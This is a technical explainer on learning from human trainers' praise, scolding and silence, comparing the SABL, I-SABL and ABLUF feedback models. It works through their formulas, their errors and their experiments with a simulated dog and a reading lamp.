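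Dropping silent steps can also distort the labels within a single state. In the six-point dog task, suppose the trainer praises every catch and scolds every wide miss, but says nothing when the dog misses by one point, because that could be bad luck. At point 4 the dog catches the rat on 55% of visits, but praise makes up 67% of the trainer's button presses there. Advise counts "rights" minus "wrongs", and this difference grows by nearly 0.3 per visit, compared with about 0.1 if the trainer had scolded every miss. Interpreting the silences would add almost no information about whether point 3 or point 4 is better, because the trainer is silent after 19% of visits to point 3 and 18% of visits to point 4.

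### Letting the trainer say "can't tell"

A designer could add confusion to SABL's feedback model. The reward-focused trainer used to illustrate SABL stays silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. Suppose that in a given state this trainer also finds a share h of the actions impossible to judge, and says nothing about them. The probability of silence after a correct action, divided by its probability after an incorrect one, becomes

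(h + (1 − h) × 0.18) / (h + (1 − h) × 0.82)

The ratio is 0.22 when h is 0, as before, but it rises to 0.65 when h is 0.5 and to 0.93 when h is 0.9, where silence gives almost no evidence about the action. A program that used 0.22 everywhere would make large errors in hard states. At h = 0.9, after five silences, it would calculate odds of about 2,000 to 1 against an action, when the evidence supports only 1.4 to 1.

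The program can't observe h, which varies from state to state. A "can't tell" button would solve this problem if trainers used it reliably. The program could treat each press as no evidence for or against the action, and count the presses to learn which states are hard. The remaining silences would again have a ratio of 0.22.

Projects that collect labels for machine learning already use similar options. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) recruited 480 people to label images. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible category, which let them express doubt without inventing a percentage.

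A trainer's "can't tell" button should be separate from any button for "neither good nor bad". In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), people compared two answers to a question and could choose either one, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". Choosing the last option could mean that both answers were bad or that the person couldn't judge them, so it is ambiguous in the same way as silence.

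The agent can ask for feedback when the trainer is silent. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) built a robot that requests attention when no action in the current state has earned more praise than blame. It waits for a minimum number of actions between requests. In a simulated cup-sorting task, this robot needed attention for an average of 19 actions, compared with 185 for a version that received it at fixed intervals, and its total reward was 11% higher.

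Twelve people then supervised a real robot while copying out a list of words. They copied 77.5% more when the robot asked for attention than when it used the earlier algorithm, which never asked. However, if a trainer can't judge any action in a state, no action there will earn praise, and the robot will keep asking about it. With a "can't tell" button, the robot could stop asking and rely on the environment's reward in that state.

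### Asking how sure the trainer is

A trainer can also attach a level of confidence to each answer. Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, had people choose between two options, such as two places on a cluttered table that a robot might carry coffee over. They also marked each choice as "very confident", "confident", "uncertain" or "very uncertain". If the options are worth R₁ and R₂ to the person, the model gives the probability of choosing the first as

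P = Φ((R₁ − R₂) / u)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and u is larger for less confident answers. If the first option is worth 1 more than the second, the probability is almost 100% at u = 0.1 but only 63% at u = 3. The program therefore learns less from hesitant choices about which option is better. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) also uses stated confidence to decide how much to trust each comparison, in a system that learns which vibrations a person likes.

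People differ in what they mean by "confident", so Peng and colleagues calibrated the scale for each user. They showed the user 50 pairs of options with assigned values, and asked them to treat the values as their own and state a confidence level for each pair. They used the average difference in value at each level to set that user's four values of u.

Eight people tested the system and rated the preferences it had learned. On one task, the average rating was 7.2 with calibrated confidence, 5.0 with uncalibrated confidence and 5.5 with a method that did not ask about confidence. When a robot had to fetch an apple, the ratings were 7.5, 6.5 and 5.3, in the same order. With so few people, these averages are rough, but they suggest that uncalibrated confidence levels are of doubtful value. Users liked being able to give a confidence level, and rated that option 8.5 on average.

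The system did better in simulation. Across three tasks, the correlation between learned and true preferences ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for the best competing method on each task. But the simulated users calculated their confidence from the exact difference in value, and the competing methods did not receive this information. Real people are less exact, and Peng and colleagues warn that the method loses its advantage with people who always answer "very confident" and becomes less accurate with those who use the confidence levels inconsistently across tasks.

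Their model also assumes that low confidence means the two options are almost equally good. But a person may hesitate either because the keyboard and the headphones on the table matter equally to them, or because they can't tell which of the two the coffee would pass over. The program tends to query the person more where confidence is low. The extra queries help if the person is unsure of the coffee's path and can get a better view, but if the two objects matter equally, they only confirm the tie.

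Confidence is also useful when several people label the same data. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a study in which using each person's stated confidence made the combined labels more accurate. It adds that the task description must be clear, since otherwise people may be unsure for reasons unrelated to the question's difficulty.

Feng (2025) describes a way to avoid the hardest questions. The program presents two pairs of options, and the person says which pair is easier to compare, then judges only that pair. This should take less effort, and the choice of pair also shows how strong the person's preferences are. The person doesn't judge the other pair, but their choice still shows that they found it harder, which silence would not have shown.

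These comparison methods all ask for two answers at a time, which may be too much for someone watching a live agent. A trainer who has to respond every two seconds, as in Loftin and colleagues' volunteer studies, could probably use a third button but not rate their own confidence on a four-level scale.

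## Modelling positive feedback for actions close to the best one

SABL and I-SABL treat all wrong actions alike, so they poorly describe a trainer who isn't sure which of two neighbouring points is better, or who is happy when the dog gets close to the right one. In the model by He and colleagues, praise becomes less likely and scolding more likely as the agent's action moves away from the preferred one. Praise at points 2 and 4 then counts as evidence for point 3, even if the dog has never gone there.

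### Feedback that changes with distance

The model needs actions that a designer can place along a line, such as the six points on an edge or the ten brightness levels of the lamp. If the agent takes action a and the trainer prefers λ(s), the distance between them is d = |a − λ(s)|. The model turns this distance into a measure of closeness:

g = e^(−d² / (2σ²))

Closeness is 1 at the preferred action and falls towards 0 along a bell curve. It determines the probability of each response:

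- positive feedback: μ+ × g
- negative feedback: μ− × [1 − (1 − ε) × g]
- silence: whatever remains

Here μ+ is the probability of praise for the preferred action, and μ− is the probability of scolding for an action very far from it. The width σ describes how lenient the trainer is about actions close to the preferred one. The constant ε, which He and colleagues set to 0.01, makes the probability of scolding for the preferred action ε × μ− rather than zero.

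These symbols are easy to confuse with those of Loftin and colleagues, who use μ+ and μ− for the probability of silence. A reward-focused trainer has μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9 in SABL, but roughly μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1 here. In SABL, ε is an error rate that applies to every judgement, whereas here it only keeps one probability from reaching zero.

The following table describes a trainer with μ+ = 0.8, μ− = 0.6, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

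| Distance from the preferred action | Positive feedback | Negative feedback | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 1 | 49% | 24% | 28% |
| 2 | 11% | 52% | 37% |
| 3 | 1% | 59% | 40% |

At distance 1, for example, g is e^(−1/2), or 0.607. The probability of praise is 0.8 × 0.607 = 0.49, and the probability of scolding is 0.6 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.607) = 0.24. That leaves 0.28 for silence (the rounded figures add up to slightly more than 1). A stricter trainer with σ = 0.5 would praise the same action only 11% of the time, and a more lenient one with σ = 2 would praise it 71% of the time.

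He and colleagues chose the bell curve because it is simple and symmetric, with a single peak. They mention alternatives, including the Cauchy distribution, which falls away more slowly. A slower fall would help the model account for slips. If the trainer above prefers point 1 but praises the dog for going to point 6 by hitting the wrong key, the bell curve gives that praise a probability of about 3 in a million, and the model sets a minimum probability only for scolding.

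### Inferring an action the dog has not tried

The program looks for the preferred action that best explains the feedback. It scores each candidate by adding the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the trainer's responses, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, as Bayes' rule does. For praise and scolding, the program can leave out μ+ and μ− because they add the same amount to every candidate's score. The next table shows how much one response from the same trainer as before adds to a candidate's score, depending on how far the candidate is from the action the agent took.

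| Distance | After praise | After scolding | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.6 | −1.64 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.29 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −0.99 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 0.0 | −0.92 |
| 4 | −8.0 | 0.0 | −0.92 |

Suppose the trainer praises the dog once at point 2 and once at point 4. Point 3 is one step from each, so its score is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. Point 2 scores 0 for its own praise and −2 for the praise at point 4, for a total of −2, and point 4 scores the same. With equal starting probabilities, these scores give the following results. The last column uses SABL with an error rate of 0.1.

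| Candidate | Distance-based model | All wrong actions alike |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1% | 5% |
| Point 2 | 21% | 41% |
| Point 3 | 56% | 5% |
| Point 4 | 21% | 41% |
| Point 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Point 6 | under 1% | 5% |

SABL cannot distinguish point 3 from point 6, because the dog has tried neither. I-SABL has the same limitation, because Loftin and colleagues define each action's score using only the feedback for that action, so an untried action always scores zero. If the trainer later scolded the dog once at each of points 2 and 4, the scolding would cancel the praise and all six points would be tied.

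In the distance-based model, each praised action lowers a candidate's log-likelihood by d² / (2σ²), where d is the distance between them. With praise alone, the most probable candidate is therefore the one closest to the average position of the praised actions. σ doesn't affect which candidate is most probable, only by how much. After praise at points 2 and 4, point 3 has a probability of 96% if σ is 0.5 but only 23% if σ is 3.

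The average depends on how often the dog visits each point. If the trainer praises the dog four times at point 4 and once at point 2, the average position is 3.6 and the program chooses point 4. A dog that starts at point 4 and collects praise there may take some time to move to point 3, much as it would under Advise. Accidental presses also shift the average. Five presses of "good" at point 3 and an accidental one at point 6 put it at 3.5, halfway between points 3 and 4.

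Mixed feedback for one action is more informative in the distance-based model than in the earlier ones. When the trainer praised point 4 three times to encourage a beginner and later scolded it twice, the six-number model ended almost where it began. The distance-based model gives points 3 and 5 a 47% probability each of being the preferred action and point 4 almost none, because the praise indicates that the preferred action is near point 4 and the scolding that it isn't point 4 itself. One press of "bad" at point 6 would then make point 3 more probable than point 5.

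### Estimating the trainer's habits with ABLUF

In practice, the program knows neither the preferred actions nor the values of μ+, μ− and σ. I-SABL handles its two unknown silence rates by averaging over all their possible values. Doing the same with three unknowns would take much more computation, and σ has no upper limit, so there is no natural range to average over. He and colleagues' algorithm, ABLUF (Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback), averages over μ+ and μ− but adjusts σ separately. It starts with a random policy and then repeats these steps:

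1. The agent takes the action that the program currently considers the preferred one. The program records the trainer's response, including silence.
2. With σ fixed, the program gives each combination of μ+ and μ− a weight according to how well it explains all the feedback so far, assuming the current policy is right.
3. Using those weights, it scores every action in every state and makes the highest-scoring action the new preferred action. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.
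4. With the policy fixed, it changes σ by one small step. Then the next state begins.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of expectation maximization. As in I-SABL, the weights come from the feedback in all states, but they affect only how silence is interpreted. The scores for praise and scolding don't depend on μ+ and μ−.

I-SABL restarts from a random guess after every response, while ABLUF continues from its current policy. Continuing from the current policy should save computation, but it may let a poor early guess persist.

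### Adjusting σ by comparing feedback rates

An obvious way to estimate σ is to compare the model's probabilities with how often the trainer actually responds. But those probabilities depend on μ+ and μ−, and steps 2 and 3 average over these values without settling on one. He and colleagues avoid the problem by using ratios, in which μ+ and μ− cancel:

- The rate of praise for an action, divided by the rate of praise for the preferred action, should be g.
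- The rate of scolding for an action, divided by the rate of scolding for the action farthest from the preferred one, should be about 1 − (1 − ε) × g.

The program adjusts σ by gradient descent, moving it in the direction that reduces the squared difference between each predicted ratio and the observed one. The step size is 0.4σ³. The factor σ³ cancels a division by σ³ in the gradient, which would otherwise make the steps tiny when σ is large.

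In an example from the paper, a trainer praises the preferred action 90% of the time and another action 50% of the time, a ratio of 0.56. If the other action is one step away and σ is currently 1, the model predicts a ratio of 0.61. The trainer praises the other action slightly less often than predicted, and σ = 0.92 would match the observed ratio. The program averages its correction over all 24 combinations of state and action in the dog's task, so this one discrepancy lowers σ by only about 0.001. Discrepancies at greater distances have more influence because the gradient contains d².

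The ratios are unreliable when feedback is scarce. After three visits to the preferred action, the observed rate of praise there can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the program has just inferred that an untried action is the preferred one, it has no rate of praise there to divide by, so it needs a rule for skipping the comparison.

Another weakness of the scolding ratio is that it relies on scolding reaching its maximum rate at the farthest action. This is reasonable for a strict trainer but not for a lenient one. For example, if a trainer prefers point 3 and has σ = 3, the farthest action is point 6, where the trainer scolds at only 40% of the maximum rate. Dividing by that low rate makes the scolding at point 4 look more severe than it is, and the result fits σ = 1.75 better than the true value. The praise ratios don't have this bias and would pull the estimate back up.

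### Errors in the printed formulas

Anyone implementing ABLUF from the paper should correct a sign in its derivation of the limit on μ+. The probabilities of praise and scolding must not add up to more than 1. In terms of closeness, this requirement is

1 − μ− − g × [μ+ − (1 − ε) × μ−] ≥ 0

Both the preprint and the published version have a plus sign inside the brackets where there should be a minus. With the plus sign, the trainer in the first table would be impossible, because the left-hand side would be −0.99 at the preferred action. This error does not affect the result, because the next line of the derivation, μ+ + εμ− ≤ 1, follows from the correct formula at g = 1. The final limit, μ+ ≤ 1 − ε, is also correct and allows μ+ to be as high as 0.99.

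A sentence in the description of step 2 gives a different limit, 1 − μ−. This limit would rule out any trainer whose μ+ and μ− add up to more than 1, including the one in the table and anyone who reliably praises the best action and scolds the worst. The paper's integrals use the correct limit, 1 − ε, and a program should use it too.

The last factor in the printed gradient for negative feedback is also wrong. It should be g, the predicted praise ratio, rather than the predicted scolding ratio. This mistake matters more in practice. At distance 3 with σ = 1, the scolding ratio is about 0.99 and g is about 0.01, so the printed formula would make the correction about 90 times too large.

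### Lucky, unlucky and confusing cases

He and colleagues set out to model trainers who praise suboptimal actions, scold the best action and stay silent when they are confused. Their model captures the praise well, but the scolding and confusion only weakly.

The trainer who praises every catch and scolds every miss is a good test of the model, because the rules of the dog's task determine the probabilities of praise and scolding. The next table compares these probabilities with the model's, using the parameters that best fit the praise, μ+ = 0.71 and σ = 1.41. Since this trainer always responds, μ− is 1. Point 3 is the best action.

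| Point | Actual praise | Praise in the model | Actual scolding | Scolding in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 71% | 29% | 1% |
| 2 or 4 | 55% | 55% | 45% | 23% |
| 1 or 5 | 26% | 26% | 74% | 64% |
| 6 | 7% | 7% | 93% | 90% |

The model matches the praise almost perfectly, partly because the rat's destination and the dog's chance of a catch both follow bell curves in this task, and combining two bell curves produces a wider one. Luck could follow a different pattern in another task, but near misses should still succeed more often than bad misses wherever similar actions have similar results.

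At the best point, however, this trainer scolds 29% of the time, while the model allows at most 1%. The program therefore treats a scolding as near proof that the action is not the preferred one. Suppose the dog goes to point 3 seven times, catches five rats and misses two, which is about what its odds predict. The trainer presses "good" five times and "bad" twice. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the program then gives point 3 a 0.4% probability of being the preferred point, and points 2 and 4 nearly 50% each. The same inference was correct for the trainer who praised and then scolded point 4, but here the scolding came from bad luck, and the program wrongly favours moving the dog one step to the side.

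The dog might return to point 3, because the trainer scolds it more often at point 4, which soon makes point 3 look better again. For this trainer, each visit to point 3 halves the odds of point 3 against point 4 on average, and each visit to point 4 multiplies them by about four. A program with these settings would keep moving between neighbouring points without settling on the best one.

Raising ε would largely solve this problem. With ε = 0.29 and μ− = 1, the formula reproduces both this trainer's praise and scolding, and the same seven responses give point 3 a probability of 61%. But He and colleagues define ε as a constant close to zero. ABLUF does not estimate it, so a designer would have to measure how often trainers scold actions they prefer.

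Even without bad luck, 0.01 is probably too low. The trainer in the first table gets fewer than 1% of button presses wrong at the preferred action. Loftin and colleagues measured error rates of 3% to 9% even where the right action was obvious. Yu and colleagues found that people with two buttons changed their answer for 24% of the clips they saw twice. If every press had the same independent chance of being wrong, the error rate would be about 14%. Many of those clips may have been borderline, so the rate for clearly good actions is probably lower, but the robot's task was deliberately simple.

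The program could also use the outcome, since it can see whether the dog caught the rat. The model ignores this and gives a "bad" the same probability after an escape as after a catch. But a "bad" after an escape may only reflect the escape, while a "bad" after a catch would be a strong sign that the trainer wants the dog somewhere else.

Silence is harder to repair. Its probability is the expression from the derivation of the limit on μ+:

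P(silence) = 1 − μ− − g × [μ+ − (1 − ε) × μ−]

As distance grows, g falls steadily, so the probability of silence can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same. In the first table, it rises from 19% to 40%. It can never be highest at middle distances, where actions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. But a trainer who uses silence to mean "not bad, but not good either", one of the meanings He and colleagues suggest, would be silent most often for those actions.

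For instance, suppose a trainer always praises the preferred action, always scolds the worst one and says nothing about the nearly correct actions in between. With μ+ at its maximum of 0.99 and μ− at 1, the model gives silence a probability of zero at every distance. The program has to lower μ+ or μ− to account for the trainer's silences, but it then also predicts some silence after the best or the worst actions, where this trainer always gives feedback.

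The model therefore treats silence much as I-SABL does, as a mild "yes" or a mild "no" depending on the trainer's habits. For the trainer in the first table, silence is a mild "no". If this trainer is confused and stays silent five times in a row at the preferred point, the program will calculate that a neighbouring point is about six times as likely to be the right one, and a point three steps away about 36 times as likely.

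### Actions with no natural distance

Pac-Man can move up, down, left or right. A designer could number these moves from 1 to 4, but the model would then predict that a trainer who wants "up" is more tolerant of "down" than of "right", only because of their order in the list. The model does not apply to such tasks unless the designer finds some other measure of closeness.

Even when actions lie on a genuine scale, errors of the same size may not matter equally. The bell curve treats a lamp that is two levels too dark the same as one that is two levels too bright, but someone who is reading may find the dark one unusable and the bright one only unpleasant.

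One alternative is to measure how much value an action loses compared with the best one. In the dog's task this gives the same order as distance, since point 4 lowers the chance of a catch by 16 percentage points and point 6 lowers it by 64. It would also work for Pac-Man, where two very different moves can be equally good. Advantage-SABL does this by tying praise to an action's advantage. However, the program needs the values, or estimates of them, and these are often what it is trying to learn.

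The values are available for a simulated trainer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates imperfect ratings by adding Gaussian noise whose spread is a fixed fraction of the range between the lowest and highest reward. Moderate noise mostly swaps neighbouring ratings, so small misjudgements are common and large ones are rare, as in He and colleagues' model. According to the paper, this may underestimate human error, because people also click the wrong button, which can produce any rating on the scale.

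When trainers compare two recordings of behaviour, the designer can measure how close the recordings are without needing a preferred action. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines several error models of this kind. In one, the trainer picks the wrong recording with probability 1/D², capped at 1, where D is the distance between the two recordings' states and actions. The error rate is 4% at a distance of 5 and 25% at a distance of 2. Another model ranks pairs by the difference between the two recordings' predicted total rewards, then reverses the answers for a chosen share of the data, starting with the closest pairs. A hybrid model combines both measures, on the grounds that two recordings can be hard to compare because they look alike or because they are about equally good.

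These models assume, as He and colleagues do, that mistakes cluster around close calls, but they make the trainer worse than guessing on the closest ones. When D is below 1, the simulated trainer is always wrong, and the reward-based model reverses every answer below its threshold. People who can't tell two recordings apart would presumably guess and be right half the time. The formulas are more useful for stress-testing a learning program than for describing a particular trainer. The reward-based model also measures closeness with the program's own estimate of the reward, so it places errors on choices that are close by that estimate, which may not be the ones a person would find hard.

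### One set of habits for every state

Like I-SABL, ABLUF assumes that the trainer's habits, which now include leniency (σ), are the same in every state. But someone adjusting the lamp might insist on an exact brightness for reading and accept almost anything for conversation. If σ is 0.5 for reading and 2 for conversation, a setting one level off should earn 14% as much praise as the preferred one for reading and 88% as much for conversation. A shared σ of 1 predicts 61% for both. The program would then give praise for a setting one level off too little weight as evidence about the reading preference and too much as evidence about the conversation preference.

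The model also has no parameter for a state in which the trainer is confused. If the dog's trainer can judge three edges of the square but not the fourth, the program still uses the same μ+ and μ− for all four. Silence at the fourth edge will distort its estimates of these parameters, and feedback at the other three will make it give too much weight to silence at the fourth.

In a related kind of training, where people suggest actions, their reliability has been found to vary between states. For *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022), 28 people suggested a robot's next action as it sorted objects by weight. They gave good advice about reaching for and grasping an object, but were wrong more often about which box it belonged in. The program therefore keeps a separate level of trust for each state, based partly on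 whether the person's recent suggestions there agree with one another. If eight of the last ten suggestions in a state are the same, that action gets a consistency score of 0.6, and if only five are, it gets 0. With the advice recorded in the first two experiments, a robot using this kind of trust learned significantly faster than one whose trust changed over time but not between states.

Hesitation may also be a sign of a confusing state. In a third experiment, participants took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. A designer could use such delays to estimate how often the trainer cannot judge an action in each state, and give silence less weight in states where this is common. Delays would not help identify confident mistakes, though. In the first experiment, participants wrongly assumed that the robot should sort the objects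 by colour, and they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave their other advice.

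## How the distance-based model did with people and simulated trainers

He and colleagues tested ABLUF in two experiments with 40 people each, one with the dog and one with the lamp, and then with simulated trainers. In both human experiments, ABLUF needed less feedback than the other programs. This is good evidence that it learns quickly when the actions lie along a line, but weaker evidence that people give feedback in the way its bell curve describes.

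### Forty people train the dog

Each trainer taught the dog once each with ABLUF, I-SABL and UCB, in random order, without knowing which program was running. The best point on each of the four edges was chosen at random beforehand. Trainers worked on one edge at a time, responding to the dog until they were satisfied with its performance there or 15 steps had passed.

UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard method for choosing among options with uncertain rewards, and it has no model of the trainer. It scores praise as 1, scolding as −1 and silence as 0, and averages the scores for each action. It then adds a bonus to the averages of actions it has seldom tried and takes the action with the highest total.

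He and colleagues measured the number of steps, the rats caught per step, and the gap between the dog's final policy and the best one. The gap is the straight-line distance between the two policies, each treated as a list of four numbers. A dog that is one point off on every edge has a gap of 2, and a dog three points off on a single edge has a gap of 3.

ABLUF did better than both rivals on all three measures (p < 0.01) in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each trainer's results across two programs. With ABLUF, most trainers finished before the 15-step limit. The paper gives graphs of these results but no averages, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

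The gap is the most informative of the three measures. The number of steps depends on when the trainer feels satisfied, and a trainer may well be satisfied when the dog has just caught three rats in a row, even if it caught them at the wrong point.

The task also suits ABLUF unusually well, because the rat's random movements follow the same kind of bell curve as the praise in ABLUF's model. The lamp task is a more independent test, because its feedback pattern came from people's own tastes.

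### Forty students choose a light level

The second experiment took place in a room with a computer and a bulb that the programs could control. Forty students found their preferred light for reading, watching videos and talking, always in that order. He and colleagues chose ten light levels as a compromise, because people have trouble telling finer steps apart and coarser steps might leave them uncomfortable.

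Each student went through the three situations four times, once with each method, in random order. With ABLUF, I-SABL and UCB, the program picked a light level and the student responded to it. In the fourth method, QUERY, students set the level themselves. There was no limit on the number of steps. When a student thought a program had learned the right level, they spent a minute in that light and then did two more rounds. The program passed if it kept the level and the student still did not want to change it.

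Since students stopped only when they were comfortable, He and colleagues treated the final level as the preferred one. They could not measure a final error, so they used the sum of squared distances between each level along the way and the final level as a rough measure of discomfort. The table gives the average and standard deviation for each situation.

| Method | Steps | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
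| ABLUF | 5.96 ± 1.50 | 13.33 ± 4.59 |
| QUERY (students set the light) | 7.85 ± 2.32 | 17.75 ± 4.68 |
| I-SABL | 8.21 ± 3.37 | 23.22 ± 11.82 |
| UCB | 14.72 ± 3.49 | 40.48 ± 11.09 |

ABLUF took 27% fewer steps than I-SABL and 24% fewer than students who set the light themselves. Over all three situations, a student gave ABLUF about 18 responses, compared with 25 for I-SABL and 44 for UCB. The differences are significant on both measures (p < 0.01). If the standard deviations describe the spread across the 40 students, the gap of 2.25 steps between ABLUF and I-SABL is nearly four times its standard error.

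If a student praised only the preferred level and scolded every other, a program that tried the ten levels in random order, without repeating any, would need 5.5 steps on average. I-SABL would behave much like this with such a student, but it actually needed 8.21 steps. Silences, changes of mind and praise for nearby levels therefore seem to have added nearly three steps per situation. ABLUF needed close to 5.5 steps with the same kind of feedback.

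Most of ABLUF's advantage on the distance score comes from finishing sooner, and only a little from keeping the light closer to the preferred level along the way. Divided by the number of steps, the score is 2.2 for ABLUF, 2.3 for QUERY and 2.8 for both I-SABL and UCB.

### Why setting the light directly took longer

Surprisingly, people reached a comfortable light level faster by judging a program's choices than by choosing for themselves. He and colleagues attribute this to people being unsure of their own preferences. Students had to compare similar levels to find the one they liked, and their large jumps between bright and dark settings added steps.

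This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Students who set the light could look at as many levels as they liked, and may have made some of the extra clicks out of curiosity. Students judging a program may have settled for a level that was close enough. That level would then count as their true preference, and the program's result would look fast and perfect.

He and colleagues could have checked for this, because every student settled on a light level four times in each situation, once with each method. If the levels chosen with ABLUF differed from those the same student chose directly, ABLUF's speed would partly reflect lower standards. The paper does not report this comparison.

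Buttons for "too bright" and "too dark" would be a stronger alternative to "good" and "bad" buttons than QUERY is. If the answers were accurate, a program could halve the remaining range each time and find any of the ten levels in at most four steps.

### Doubts about the UCB baseline

The paper's formula for UCB appears to be upside down. If the program has seen state s a total of tₛ times and tried action a there tₛ,ₐ times, the usual bonus is

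√(2 ln tₛ / tₛ,ₐ)

which shrinks as the program repeats an action. The paper prints

√(2 ln tₛ,ₐ / tₛ)

which rewards repetition. After 15 steps, an action tried ten times would have a bonus of 0.55 and an action tried once would have none. For an untried action, the formula has no value at all, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This could be a printing error, but a program that followed the printed formula would explore very little and could easily get stuck on the first action that earned praise.

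The lighting scores don't settle this. Standard UCB tries every action at least once, and students could not finish while the program was still changing the light, so they would have seen all ten levels. The squared distances from a student's preferred level would then add up to at least 85 per situation, even if that level was in the middle of the range. The published score is 40.48, so either the program did not try every level or the published scores are not squared. Without squaring, the distances for one pass through the ten levels add up to between 25 and 45, which fits the published score much better.

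If He and colleagues used standard UCB, its 14.72 steps are unsurprising, because it needed ten steps just to try each level once. Either way, the comparison with UCB is weak evidence for ABLUF. The comparison with I-SABL matters more, because I-SABL also models the trainer.

### Is I-SABL's fixed error rate unfair?

He and colleagues ran I-SABL with an error rate of 0.1, which they describe as its original setting. This is probably too low for the dog's task, because a trainer who bases feedback on catches and misses errs far more often than that at and near the best point.

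A better value for the error rate would probably not have helped much, though, because the rate mainly affects the weight of silence in I-SABL's scores, and only slightly. For the reward-focused trainer in the earlier examples, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 changes that weight from −0.69 to −0.78 times the weight of a press of "good".

I-SABL's greater handicap is that it learns nothing about point 3 from praise at point 4. He and colleagues designed ABLUF to remove this limitation, so it is fair to compare the two programs on it. But ABLUF also searches for the best policy in a different way, and we cannot tell from the human experiments how much each difference contributed.

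### Simulated trainers who follow the model

He and colleagues used simulated trainers to isolate how ABLUF learns σ, which represents the trainer's leniency. These trainers followed the feedback model exactly, with σ = 1 and random values of μ+ and μ−. ABLUF started with σ = 3 and adjusted it during training, while three simplified versions kept σ fixed at 0.1, 1 or 3. For an action one step away from the preferred one, the model predicts virtually no praise when σ is 0.1, 61% of the maximum when σ is 1, and 95% when σ is 3.

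The researchers tried 3, 6 and 9 actions with 4 states, and then 2 and 6 states with 3 actions. They allowed 15 steps per state and used versions of both the dog task and the lamp task.

ABLUF did significantly better than I-SABL and UCB (p < 0.01). The version that knew the true σ did even better than ABLUF, and the versions with a wrong σ generally did worse. With only two states and three actions, ABLUF and the simplified versions performed about equally well. Learning σ is therefore worthwhile when the designer doesn't know it, but a designer with a good estimate from earlier trainers should probably start from that.

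Adding actions hurt every program, because there were more wrong choices and the worst of them were further from the best action. Adding states barely changed the number of rats caught per step, but it widened the gap between the learned policy and the best one. He et al. conclude that the policy got worse with little effect on the catch rate. A simpler explanation is that the gap adds up errors across states. A dog that is one point off in every state has a gap of 1.4 with two states and 2.4 with six, though it performs equally well in both cases.

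The graphs of these simulations also do not match the printed rules of the dog's task. In one test with six points, every program caught fewer than a quarter of the rats. Under the printed formulas, a dog that picked points at random would catch between 34% and 40%, depending on where the best point was. The results would make sense if the software had scaled down the chances of a catch to add up to 1 across the six points. A random dog would then catch 17%, and a dog that always went to the best point would catch about 29%. If the human experiment used the same software, its trainers saw the dog miss most of the time even when it chose the best point, which made their task much more confusing than it would have been under the printed formulas.

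### When ABLUF misjudges leniency

ABLUF usually recovered σ well in the simulations, but it did badly in the smallest setting (two states and three actions) and in the four-state setting with the most actions (nine). In the smallest setting, it found the best actions before it had collected enough feedback to estimate σ, and an accurate value hardly mattered there. In the nine-action setting, 15 steps per state gave it only 60 responses for 36 combinations of state and action, so the ratios it uses to adjust σ were unreliable. He and colleagues expect that more feedback would fix this problem.

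The lamp experiment provided even less data. It had 30 combinations of situation and light level, but a typical student gave only about 18 responses before ABLUF had found all three levels. ABLUF therefore probably had a poor estimate of how lenient each student was, and its success with the lamp more likely came from the bell curve itself than from adapting to each person. The paper doesn't report the values of σ that ABLUF learned from people.

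### Simulated trainers who do not follow the model

In another test, with four states and six actions, He and colleagues gave simulated trainers random probabilities of praise, scolding and silence for each action. The feedback therefore didn't have to follow a bell curve, and a trainer could praise a distant point more often than a near one. ABLUF still did better than I-SABL, UCB and the versions with a fixed σ.

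He and his colleagues call this the worst case, but they still required the best action in every state to have the highest probability of praise and the lowest probability of scolding. They consider this restriction mild because it follows from what "best action" means. That is true if the best action is the one the trainer prefers and the trainer's feedback reflects that preference. But if it is the action with the highest expected reward, trainers can violate the restriction by encouraging a near miss or by wrongly believing that rats favour point 4. The restriction excludes the trainers for whom more feedback makes the error worse. The random trainers also kept the same probabilities throughout, so the test doesn't cover people who become stricter or stop responding once the agent improves.

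ABLUF's advantage here is hard to attribute to its feedback model. When praise is unrelated to distance, praise at points 2 and 4 is not evidence for point 3, so spreading it to neighbouring points should not help. He et al. suggest that ABLUF can learn an approximate model of such trainers. ABLUF may also search better than I-SABL when there are only 15 steps. If so, that could also explain some of its advantage with people.

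### Testing the feedback model directly

These results all concern how fast the programs learned. The feedback model makes the more specific prediction that praise falls off along a bell curve as actions move away from the preferred one. He and colleagues could have checked this, since students in the lamp experiment alone gave the three programs about 3,500 responses to known light levels. A count of how often they praised levels one, two and three steps from their final choice would show whether the curve fits, and whether people scold their preferred level more often than the model's 1% limit allows. The paper doesn't report this count for either experiment, or how often people praised suboptimal actions, although the model was built to account for that behaviour.

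The lamp experiment is also a poor test of how to interpret silence, because students who did not want to answer "good" or "bad" had to press a third button labelled "No Feedback". He and colleagues added it to record responses accurately, and it did prevent the program from mistaking an absent or distracted student for a silent one. But it also made silence a deliberate answer. Unlike a trainer who has stopped watching, a student who pressed the button had looked at the light and decided that neither verdict fitted.

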